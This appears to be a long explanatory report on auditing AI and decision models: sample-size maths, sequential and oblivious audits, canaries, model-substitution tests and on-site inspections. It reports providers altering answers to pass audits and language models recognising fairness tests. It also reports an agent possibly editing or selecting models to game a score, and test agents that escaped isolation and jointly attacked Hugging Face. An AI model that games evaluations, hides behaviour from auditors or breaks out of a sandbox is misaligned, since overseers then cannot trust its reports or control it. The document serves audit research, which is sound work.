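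Now suppose the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. This 10-point gap is twice the permitted one. The standard error is 4.95 points, so the lender passes if chance lowers the measured gap by at least 5 points, or 1.01 standard errors, which happens about 16% of the time.

An auditor who presumes compliance avoids most false accusations by accusing a lender only when the measured gap is about 13 points or more, the threshold calculated earlier. But with 200 applicants per group, the auditor then catches the lender with the 10-point gap only about 26% of the time. The auditor needs a larger sample to catch that lender more often without accusing more innocent ones.

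Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of condemning a lender exactly at the limit and wants an 80% chance of catching the one with the 10-point gap. As before, the measured gap has to exceed the limit by 1.645 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. The 5 points between the limit and the true gap must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors, and solving for the number of people in each group gives

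$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 1{,}212$$

Singh and colleagues give a version of this formula with 1.96 in place of 1.645. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test and would raise the number to about 1,540.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the limit, so violations just above the limit take very large samples to prove. If the lender approved 44% of group B, a gap of 6 points, the auditor would need about 31,000 people per group. Under a presumption of breach, even a perfectly fair lender that approves half of each group needs a sample of about 1,700 per group for an 80% chance of being cleared.

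Some groups are too small for an auditor to reach a statistical conclusion about them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before the auditor can show a statistically significant disadvantage, even if the model refuses every member.

An audit result should include its margin of error. With 200 people per group and a measured gap of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points. With 1,212 people per group, it runs from about 6 to 14. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) argue that such an interval is often more useful than a pass or fail, and that an auditor can still declare a breach if the whole interval lies above the limit.

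### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The calculation above holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Checking the results after every hundred applicants would again cause the false alarms that come with repeated testing, but waiting for the full sample is wasteful when a violation is obvious early on.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the lender is breaking the rule. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round the auditor queries one applicant from each group and updates the gambler's wealth:

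$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_t\,(a_t - b_t - \varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the model approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, $b_t$ is the same for group B, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of 0.05. The stake $\lambda_t$ is zero or positive and small enough that the wealth never becomes negative. The gambler must choose the stake before seeing the round's answers.

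With a stake of 0.1, wealth grows by 9.5% when the model approves only the applicant from A, falls by 10.5% when it approves only the applicant from B, and falls by 0.5% when both get the same answer. If the lender complies, these bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 40 times the starting wealth is at most 1 in 40. The auditor runs a second series of bets with the groups swapped and reports a breach as soon as either series reaches 40 times its starting wealth. The chance of wrongly reporting a breach is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the result after every answer.

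A test that allows early stopping can require more queries than a fixed plan. For the lender with approval rates of 50% and 40%, wealth typically reaches 40 after about 1,450 pairs, compared with 1,212 pairs in the fixed plan. Early stopping saves queries when the violation is larger than the auditor expected. With approval rates of 60% and 35%, wealth reaches 40 in about 95 pairs if the stake is well chosen. The auditor does not have to know the gap beforehand, because the method of Chugg and colleagues adjusts the stake automatically from earlier answers.

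Trials on credit, census and insurance data compared the betting test with an ordinary test that an auditor repeats after each batch. The ordinary test raised far too many false alarms unless it was corrected for the repeats, and the corrected version usually took longer than the betting test. The betting test also remains valid if the lender retrains its model during the audit, although a breach then concerns the whole period and cannot be attributed to one version of the model.

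This test can show a breach but cannot show compliance, because the audit of a compliant lender usually continues until the budget runs out. To show compliance, the auditor has to bet against the opposite hypothesis, that the gap exceeds 5 points.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a sequential test that can stop with either verdict. In trials on models that predict income, with a tolerance of 5 points, the test needed about 190 queries on average when the true gap was 17 points and about 2,350 when it was 9. At the 9-point gap, a quarter of the audits were still inconclusive at the 4,000-query limit. The stopping thresholds have no exact error guarantee, so the betting test is the safer choice where a company might challenge the result in court.

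### Choosing the most informative queries

Random sampling uses many queries on applicants whose result the auditor could have predicted. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some secret income cutoff. Testing an income in the middle of the possible range shows which half contains the cutoff. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, narrow the cutoff to about a thousandth of the original range. The auditor can then calculate both approval rates from the incomes in each group, without sending more applications.

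This is a simple case of active auditing, in which the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out the theory for more complex models. The auditor starts with the family of models that the lender's model belongs to and discards every model that contradicts an answer. The audit ends when the remaining models all have nearly the same gap.

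Random sampling needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries to estimate the gap to within an error of $\epsilon$. The active method needs on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ queries for a weighted sum of $d$ inputs and well-behaved data. With 10 inputs and an error of 1 percentage point, these expressions come to 10,000 and about 46, but they omit constant factors that could change both numbers considerably.

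The theory assumes that the auditor knows which family of models the lender's model belongs to and the make-up of the population. If the model belongs to another family, the estimate may be wrong without any warning. Yan and Zhang's best algorithm also takes too long to run in practice, so they offer a faster randomised one.

Hartmann and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, where the family of possible models is far too large to search. They train two small stand-in models to match the answers received so far, one with the largest disparity those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the system with the texts on which the two disagree most.

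They measured disparity as the difference between two groups in how well the model ranks true cases above false ones. To estimate it within 0.02 for a hate-speech detector, they needed 144 queries, compared with 5,956 using random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies, they needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a looser margin of 0.05, they needed 148 instead of 212 for GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller saving.

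The larger reduction in queries came from a detector that the researchers had built to be severely biased, so the result for GPT-4.1-mini is probably a better guide to commercial systems. Even there, the method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 queries or so, and its interval was not guaranteed to contain the true value. The method also requires training the stand-in models repeatedly, so an auditor needs fewer queries but more computing. The reduction is most useful when the provider limits queries or charges a lot for them.

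### Bounds on rare failures

A safety auditor may care less about an average than about a failure that almost never happens. Suppose 3,000 independent queries produce no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

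A system that answers a million such requests a month could therefore still fail on about 1,000 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million queries without a failure.

The queries also have to be independent. If the auditor asks 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model fails on a question in every wording or in none, the audit contains only 300 independent trials and the bound rises to 1%. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem, because each job posting in their study supplied four pairs of candidates. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole postings instead of single pairs.

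The bound covers only the kind of input that the auditor sampled. Testing 3,000 ordinary customer questions reveals little about how the system responds to someone trying to make it misbehave. Auditors test for that with red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that cause failures. Hartmann and colleagues point out that red teaming can show a failure exists but does not estimate how common it is. An auditor who finds five failures in 100 hostile prompts cannot report a 5% failure rate for customers.

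### Chatbots and agents

The lender's model gives one of two answers, but a chatbot may answer the same question with a different paragraph each time. The auditor therefore needs a written rule for what counts as a failure and a grader, either a person or another model, to apply it. The grader's mistakes affect the result. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 answers. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, that is about ten false alarms for every real failure. Someone should therefore check the flagged answers by hand, along with a sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

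Repeating a question shows how consistent the chatbot is but adds less information than a new question. With $m$ questions and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{m\,r}$$

where the first $\sigma^2$ measures how much results differ between questions and the second how much they differ between runs of the same question. Extra runs shrink only the second part. Auditors often set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even this does not guarantee identical answers, and it may not be the setting that customers get.

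The form of the question also affects the result. Some name-based audits of language models have found an advantage for minority applicants, and others a penalty. One proposed explanation was that models favour minorities when they rate people one at a time but penalise some of them when they rank people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, but they did find that candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. That effect was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured in the rankings, so an auditor should randomise the order of candidates.

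Side-by-side comparisons can also be uninformative and easy to recognise as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then spread the names across applications of different quality and estimated the effect of names over many requests. The models volunteered that these disguised requests were fairness tests only 2% of the time. Disguise matters because a system that can recognise an audit may answer it differently from a customer's request.

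An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Small error rates add up over such a task. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, a 50-step task would go wrong about 39% of the time. The auditor should therefore sample whole tasks, with the tools and permissions the agent has in real use. The auditor should also examine the agent's actions as well as its final message, because the message is not evidence that the agent left alone the files it should not have touched.

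Vohra and Ravikiran caution that passing a test in one format does not show that a model would pass in the other formats a company might use. In their tests, though, it made no difference whether the model wrote its decision as text or submitted it through a software command.

### Explanations as evidence

Many systems generate an explanation with each decision, but that explanation is just another output, and nothing ensures that it matches the calculation behind the decision.

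The mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. The models wrote their decision before their reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced the decision. They chose the reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report, such as debt relative to income or insufficient collateral. The two versions of each application differed only in the neighbourhood, which none of the codes mentions, although "Other" could cover it.

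When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B gave 2.46 reasons on average, against 2.27 for the same applicants in White neighbourhoods. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. An applicant reading either list would have learned about debts or collateral, but not about the effect of the address. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help, and it widened the difference in how often they cited "Other", the hardest reason to contest.

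The reasons human lenders give deserve similar caution. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential mortgage records from 2018 to 2021, in which lenders gave "Other" as a reason more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants.

An auditor can use an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a lender's refusal letter cites the applicant's debts, the auditor can resubmit the application with lower debts. If the model approves it, debt mattered, but the neighbourhood may have mattered too, so the auditor should also restore the debts and change only the address. If the model still refuses with no debts at all, the letter misled the applicant about what to fix. That is a fault even if the lender had good grounds for the refusal.

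## Detecting answers altered for the audit

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched for fraudulent ads in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff noticed, according to a Reuters report based on internal company documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025). They worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and then none for four days. Japan never introduced the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

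Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading because the company had removed the ads from its platforms as well, according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). The search results were genuine, but they no longer showed how common scams were, because Meta had removed scam ads more thoroughly where regulators were likely to look. The company then compiled keyword lists for other countries and had its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new library search. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads breached the Digital Services Act, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

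The lender has an easier task than Meta had. It only has to recognise the auditor's 400 applications and answer a few of them differently.

### How many answers the lender has to change

Suppose the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B in the audit set, a gap of 10 points. Each group has 200 members, so one changed answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point. The lender can therefore pass the audit by changing ten of the 400 answers, which cuts the measured gap to the permitted 5 points.

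Godinot and colleagues give the general rule. If $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit set, the number of changes $m$ needed to pass is at least

$$m \ge \big\lceil (\Delta_S - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \big\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Unequal groups make cheating easier. With 360 applicants from A and 40 from B, each answer in group B is worth 2.5 points, and two changes are enough.

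A larger audit set doesn't make an auditor who checks a fixed number of answers more likely to find a false one. With 2,000 applicants from each group, the lender would have to change 100 answers instead of ten, but that is still 2.5% of the total.

### Canaries

A canary is a test input whose true answer the auditor already knows. For the lender, that answer is the decision a real customer received, whether or not it was a good one. The auditor could recruit people who recently applied for a loan and include their applications in the audit set. If the lender refused someone in March but reports an approval to the auditor in April, it has to explain the difference.

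Let $k$ be the number of canaries, $n$ the size of the audit set and $q$ the probability that the provider fails to recognise a given canary. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of exposing at least one changed answer as

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With ten changed answers out of 400 and $q = 0.8$, each canary has a 2% chance of exposing the lender. Five canaries would expose it about 10% of the time, and fifty about 64%. The auditor would need 149 canaries for a 95% chance, which is more than a third of the audit set. Hiding a larger gap is easier to detect because the lender has to change more answers. If the true gap were 20 points, the lender would have to change 30 answers, and fifty canaries would expose it about 95% of the time.

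The formula assumes that a canary is as likely as any other input to be among the changed answers. An auditor can raise the chance of detection by placing canaries among the answers the lender is most likely to change. A lender that wants to shrink the gap has reason to change only refusals in group B and approvals in group A. The example has 120 such refusals and 100 such approvals. If the auditor places 25 canaries among the refusals and 25 among the approvals, they catch the lender at least 82% of the time, whichever kind of answer it changes, provided that the 400 applicants as a whole still form a random sample.

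A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a retrained model. If a routine update changes 1% of decisions, an honest lender tested with fifty canaries has a 39% chance of producing at least one mismatch. The auditor therefore needs to know which version of the model the lender used for each canary's original application, or must allow for a normal rate of mismatches before accusing the lender.

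### Checking the answers against known outcomes

An auditor who has no past decisions to compare may still know something about the task. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider an auditor with a dataset of correct answers, such as which people in a census sample have a job. The audited model predicts employment, and the auditor calculates how often it is wrong:

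$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer for person $x$, and the sum counts the mistakes. An unaltered model also makes some mistakes, but changing answers to even out the results for two groups will usually produce more. The auditor reports manipulation if the error exceeds a threshold.

The dataset has to stay private because a provider that knows both the dataset and the threshold can always choose answers that are fair and accurate enough to pass. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the provider would fail whatever it answered. A public benchmark is therefore useless for detecting altered answers. The auditor should also collect the data independently, because a company that publishes its own sample as proof of fairness can pick one that hides unfairness.

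The method fails completely if the correct answers show no gap between the groups. Manipulating the model's answers to even them out then moves them closer to the truth, so they look more accurate than the honest ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on US census data from Minnesota and on photographs of celebrities. Their simulated provider applied standard methods for repairing unfair models only to the audit set, and could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between the groups. The auditor set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model that could be trained for the task, and used audit sets of between 100 and 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise a smile, the provider could hide less unfairness as the audit set grew, and eventually none. In the other three tests, it could still hide some unfairness even with the largest sets.

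Recognising a smile is easy, so all reasonable models have similar error rates and extra mistakes stand out. On harder tasks, honest models differ more. Across the experiments, their error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%. The lender's ten changed answers would add at most 2.5 percentage points to its error rate, so an auditor could easily conclude that the lender just had a slightly worse model. Errors in loan decisions are also harder to count, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

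### Comparing the auditor's answers with the customers'

Large companies often answer regulators and researchers through a separate interface from the one the public uses. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for data access and its public one. Such discrepancies don't prove an intention to deceive, since they may be technical faults, but the researchers could only find them because they had access to both interfaces.

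*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on the audit interface alone cannot detect a manipulation that meets the legal limit, however many queries the auditor sends, because a fair model could have produced exactly the same answers. The paper therefore proposes a two-source audit, which checks some of the answers against what ordinary users see.

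The comparison is simple for social media because a post that appears on the website should also appear in the audit data, so a single unexplained difference is enough to raise suspicion. It is harder for hiring software, where the two sources may record different information. The audit interface might have a field for the candidate's sex while the public form accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to infer sex from the first name. A rule based on the last letter of French first names correctly identified the sex of 94.2% of the people in the researchers' test data.

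Some mismatches will then occur even if the provider is honest. Among 127 compared answers, an error rate of 5.8% produces about seven mismatches on average. More than 12 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can flag any result above 12.

The researchers simulated a company whose model predicted high incomes for women only 0.24 times as often as for men. The legal minimum was a ratio of 0.8, and to appear to meet it the company had to change about 32% of the unfavourable answers for women. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it detected the changes 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons made detection practically certain. But each comparison left one fewer query for measuring unfairness, so that estimate became much less precise.

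For this check to work in practice, the company must not recognise the auditor on its public site. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing network addresses and behaving like ordinary users. The company also must not influence how the auditor estimates the name rule's error rate. If it could persuade the auditor to expect 15% mismatches instead of 6%, it could pass off its altered answers as noise.

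Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend judging unfairness and manipulation separately, because the two call for different legal responses. A lender that altered ten answers when its true approval gap was only 4 points would have complied with the limit on the gap but still deceived the auditor.

An auditor of loans can't freely compare the lender's answers to customers with its answers to the audit, because submitting invented applications as a customer may be a crime. The practical alternative is to collect canaries by asking genuine applicants what decisions they received and resubmitting their details through the audit interface.

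### Hiding the questions from the provider

In the August 2026 paper that contains the canary formula, Godinot and colleagues also describe another approach, the oblivious audit. The auditor hides the audit set inside a larger set of cases, and the provider has to answer all of them before the audit. The audit is called oblivious because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor reads.

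The protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applicants.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that prevents it from changing the table later.
3. The auditor draws 400 applicants at random and retrieves only their answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

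Private information retrieval lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. Suppose the table $D$ has one column for each position the auditor might want. The auditor writes a list $e_i$ with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, encrypts it, and sends it to the provider. Multiplying the table by this list picks out column $i$. The encryption scheme allows the provider to do the multiplication without decrypting the list:

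$$D \cdot \text{Enc}(e_i) = \text{Enc}(D \cdot e_i)$$

The provider sees only encrypted numbers, and the auditor decrypts the result. The model needs no changes and never runs on encrypted data. Running it on encrypted data would be far slower, because every layer of a neural network would require encrypted multiplications.

Retrieving an answer takes little time or traffic. With a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, one lookup took 1.1 milliseconds and used about 8 kibibytes of traffic. At that rate, 400 lookups would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, one lookup took 3.6 seconds. These figures leave out the preparation, and the provider must also run its model on every candidate. That takes little computation for a credit-scoring model but could take a lot for a large language model.

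A provider can still cheat by changing answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes would be enough. Let $\Delta_C$ be the gap in the candidate set, $N_{\min}$ the size of its smaller group, and $\delta$ the risk of failure that the provider accepts. It passes with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if it makes

$$m = \left\lceil \left( \Delta_C - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}} \right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

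well-chosen changes. The square root is a safety margin. The provider doesn't know which applicants the auditor will draw, so it has to push the gap in the whole candidate set below the limit by enough to survive an unlucky sample.

This formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but it doesn't prove that the provider needs that many. The bound behind the margin is cautious, so a provider may often pass with fewer. The paper's abstract and introduction nonetheless describe the result as forcing a provider to make more changes.

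The larger set also helps less than it seems to. If both groups make up the same proportions of the candidate set as of the audit set, a candidate set five times as large requires five times as many changes, so the share changed stays the same. The canaries' ability to detect cheating depends on that share, which rises only because of the safety margin.

In the lender example, changing ten of the 400 answers guarantees a pass in an ordinary audit. In an oblivious audit with 1,000 candidates from each group, changing the same share, 50 of 2,000, reduces the gap in the candidate set to exactly the 5-point limit. The auditor's random sample is about as likely to show a gap above the limit as below it, so the lender passes only about half the time. If the lender changes 100 answers, it closes the gap completely and raises its chance of passing to about 74%. But if the auditor uses fifty canaries,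 the lender's chance of being caught also rises, from 64% to 87%.

As the earlier sample-size calculations showed, 400 applicants are too few to test a 5-point limit reliably. With a sample that small, the formula's safety margin for a 95% chance of passing is 21 points, and no lender can reduce its gap to 21 points below a 5-point limit. With 10,000 sampled applicants from each group, the margin falls to 3 points, and changing about 4% of answers is enough.

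Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on real datasets. In each case the simulated provider wanted to hide half of its gap, the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and canaries went unrecognised with probability 0.8. Four of their seven comparisons came out as follows:

| Data and groups | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary | Detection with 50 canaries, oblivious |
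|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changed answers roughly quadrupled because the set was about twice as large and the share of answers changed doubled. The share doubled because the safety margin was larger than the limit in all seven comparisons, so the calculation assumes that the provider closes its entire gap instead of half of it. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

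How well canaries work depends heavily on the groups being compared. In the hate-speech test, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates and the gap between groups was less than 1 point, so the provider needed to alter only a handful of answers, and fifty canaries almost never found one of them. Godinot and colleagues recommend balanced groups and a candidate set that represents the provider's real customers. If the candidates don't represent those customers, the provider can answer all of the candidates truthfully and still treat its customers unfairly.

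### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A provider may also answer every question truthfully and then switch to another model. Some auditing methods try to prevent this by choosing questions whose answers determine how the model must treat people the auditor didn't ask about. For example, if the lender's model uses a single income cutoff and its answers establish that cutoff, the lender can't change the gap much later without contradicting them.

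This works only for rigid models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that if a provider's family of models is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions estimates the gap better than random sampling. With such a family, the answer about one applicant doesn't restrict the answer about any other. Their experiments with increasingly flexible models agree with the theory, and the large models that companies commonly use were particularly hard to audit in this way.

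Active auditing, in which the auditor chooses questions carefully, saves few queries unless the provider is honest or the model is simple.

### Cherry-picked models

A provider doesn't have to falsify any answers if it can find a model that gives the ones it wants. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task. Chou and colleagues call a model near-equal to the best one if its error $L$ satisfies

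$$L(f) \le (1+\eta)\,L^*$$

where $L^*$ is the error of the best model and $\eta$ is a small tolerance such as 1%. They measure error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened.

A provider can exploit this freedom by editing the parameters of a finished model, or by training many models and keeping the most convenient. They require different checks:

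| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and recorded answers | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the chance to query the model | Undetected | Undetected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| Also a selection plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

If someone has edited the parameters, the auditor can rerun the training code and get a different model from the one in use. But if the provider trained hundreds of models and selected one, that model passes the test because the code does produce it, and the provider doesn't mention the ones it discarded. Chou and colleagues assume that the provider won't risk the penalties for forging code or records.

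To measure how many decisions a developer could change by choosing among near-equal models, the researchers trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four public datasets. The models differed in type, settings, random starting values and treatment of missing data, all choices that a developer could defend. For each person in the test data, the researchers checked whether any near-equal model reversed the decision of the model an honest analyst would have chosen. With a tolerance of 1%, at least one model reversed the decision for 48.5% of applicants in a German credit dataset, 38.4% of defendants scored with COMPAS data, 12.8% of applicants for home-equity credit, and 4.6% of people in a dataset on income.

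These figures describe one person at a time, so they don't mean that a single model reversed half of the German credit decisions. They matter most in a dispute over one case, where a lender could present a respectable model that confirms its refusal. Requiring the model to do well on several measures, including the impact ratio used in New York, reduced the German figure to 35.0% and the COMPAS figure to 22.9%.

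Selection can also shift totals. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was attributable to climate change. Their reference model gave 32%. Models with nearly the same accuracy gave estimates from −11% to 48%, so an expert hired by either side in a lawsuit could have found one that supported that side. The additional measures narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%.

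It is often good for a lender to choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the smallest approval gap. If the lender then uses that model for customers, it treats applicants more equally and loses almost no accuracy. But if the lender knows the audit set and picks the model that does best on those 400 people, part of the model's small gap will be luck. The auditor can prevent this by drawing new applicants after the lender has committed to a model.

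When the question is how the provider chose its model, Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration. Before training, the provider files a plan that lists the data, the types of model and settings it will try, and the rule for choosing among the results. The auditor later checks that following the rule leads to the model in use. Drug trial regulators already require companies to fix their statistical analysis beforehand. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no field that requires models to be pre-registered, though some researchers do so voluntarily.

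A provider can also get around pre-registration by searching in secret for a convenient model and then registering a plan that will produce it. The auditor could make this harder by supplying the random starting values after registration, or by requiring the provider to train on data that arrived later.

The plan also goes out of date when a company keeps revising its model. For such systems, Chou and colleagues suggest keeping date-stamped versions, so that a court can judge a contested refusal by the version that made it and the lender can't substitute a more favorable one during the dispute.

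Another possible remedy is to let an independent expert train a rival model and then reconcile the two. An algorithm called Reconcile finds groups of people on whom the two models disagree, corrects whichever model is further from the recorded outcomes, and repeats until they mostly agree. It helps less when someone has chosen a model in order to reverse a decision. On the COMPAS data, when researchers picked the rival model this way, both models ended up with the reversed decision in 31.0% of cases, compared with 7.5% when the rival was drawn at random.

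This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers increasingly leave programming to AI agents, and Chou and colleagues warn that an agent told to improve a score might search for a convenient model, or edit one, without its user noticing. A registered plan would help expose that too.

### Testing whether customers get the audited model

If the lender's model always gives the same answer to the same application, the auditor can check for a substitute by comparing answers one by one. Language models usually vary their wording, so two different replies to the same prompt may come from the same model, and the auditor has to compare distributions of replies instead.

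Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service that claims to run it, and collects several replies from each. A function $k$ scores how similar two replies are, and the auditor calculates

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

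where $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the service. If both run the same model, replies from different sources are as similar to each other as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sources many times and recalculates it.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. The test doesn't identify the reason for a difference. A service may have compressed the model to save money or used different settings, without meaning to mislead anyone.

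Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, so anyone can run a trusted copy. An auditor has no such copy of a secret model, but can collect replies as an ordinary customer and compare them with those from the audit interface. This comparison would show whether the two channels differ, but not which model either one runs.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found that tests based on replies alone often missed when a service swapped in a lightly compressed version of the model or sent only some requests to a cheaper one. Word probabilities were more informative, but many services don't reveal them. The paper therefore also covers attestation, in which the hardware certifies what code it is running.

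These tests cover only the period when the auditor collects replies. A provider could change models the next day, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison at times the provider can't predict.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in an audit even if its provider has done nothing to alter the answers. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually identified an obvious fairness test but rarely mentioned a disguised one. This contrast may overstate how well the disguise worked. The researchers asked the models directly about the obvious tests, which may have suggested the answer, and a model can also detect a test without mentioning it.

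A model that recognises a test may not change its decision. To find out, the auditor can submit the same cases in an obvious and a disguised form and compare the results. Proof that customers and the auditor use the same parameters is not enough, because an unchanged model can respond differently to a test and a real request. An oblivious audit doesn't help either if all the candidate cases look like test questions. The best test cases are real customer requests, with their original wording, typing errors and attached files, submitted through the channel that customers use.

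## Inspecting a model on the company's premises

A provider that refuses to let its model leave its premises can let examiners inspect it there. The examiners work on the provider's computers under a confidentiality agreement, sometimes with an employee watching. At the lender, two examiners might spend a week running the model on thousands of stored applications, searching the training data, and asking the staff who set the cutoff how they chose it. They would leave with a measurement of the approval gap and notes reviewed by the lender, while the model's parameters would stay on the lender's servers.

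Before the visit, the examiners and the provider agree on the questions, the records and people the examiners may consult, what they may copy, and who reads the report before publication. Any of these terms can protect a real secret or hide a bad result, so readers of the report need to know them. The examiners also rely on the provider's machines to run the same model that customers use.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

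After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in three researchers to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a test of hacking skills, had begun communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the researchers' findings and the conditions they worked under.

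The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how staff had assembled the data. After reading it, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to resolve these questions and run more experiments. The researchers noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set on a third visit in mid-August. The extra four days clearly improved the evidence, but they depended entirely on OpenAI's invitation.

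The material they received included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also let them run its models at unusually high volume to analyse this material. METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free usage credits and estimates that the work used about $400,000 of them.

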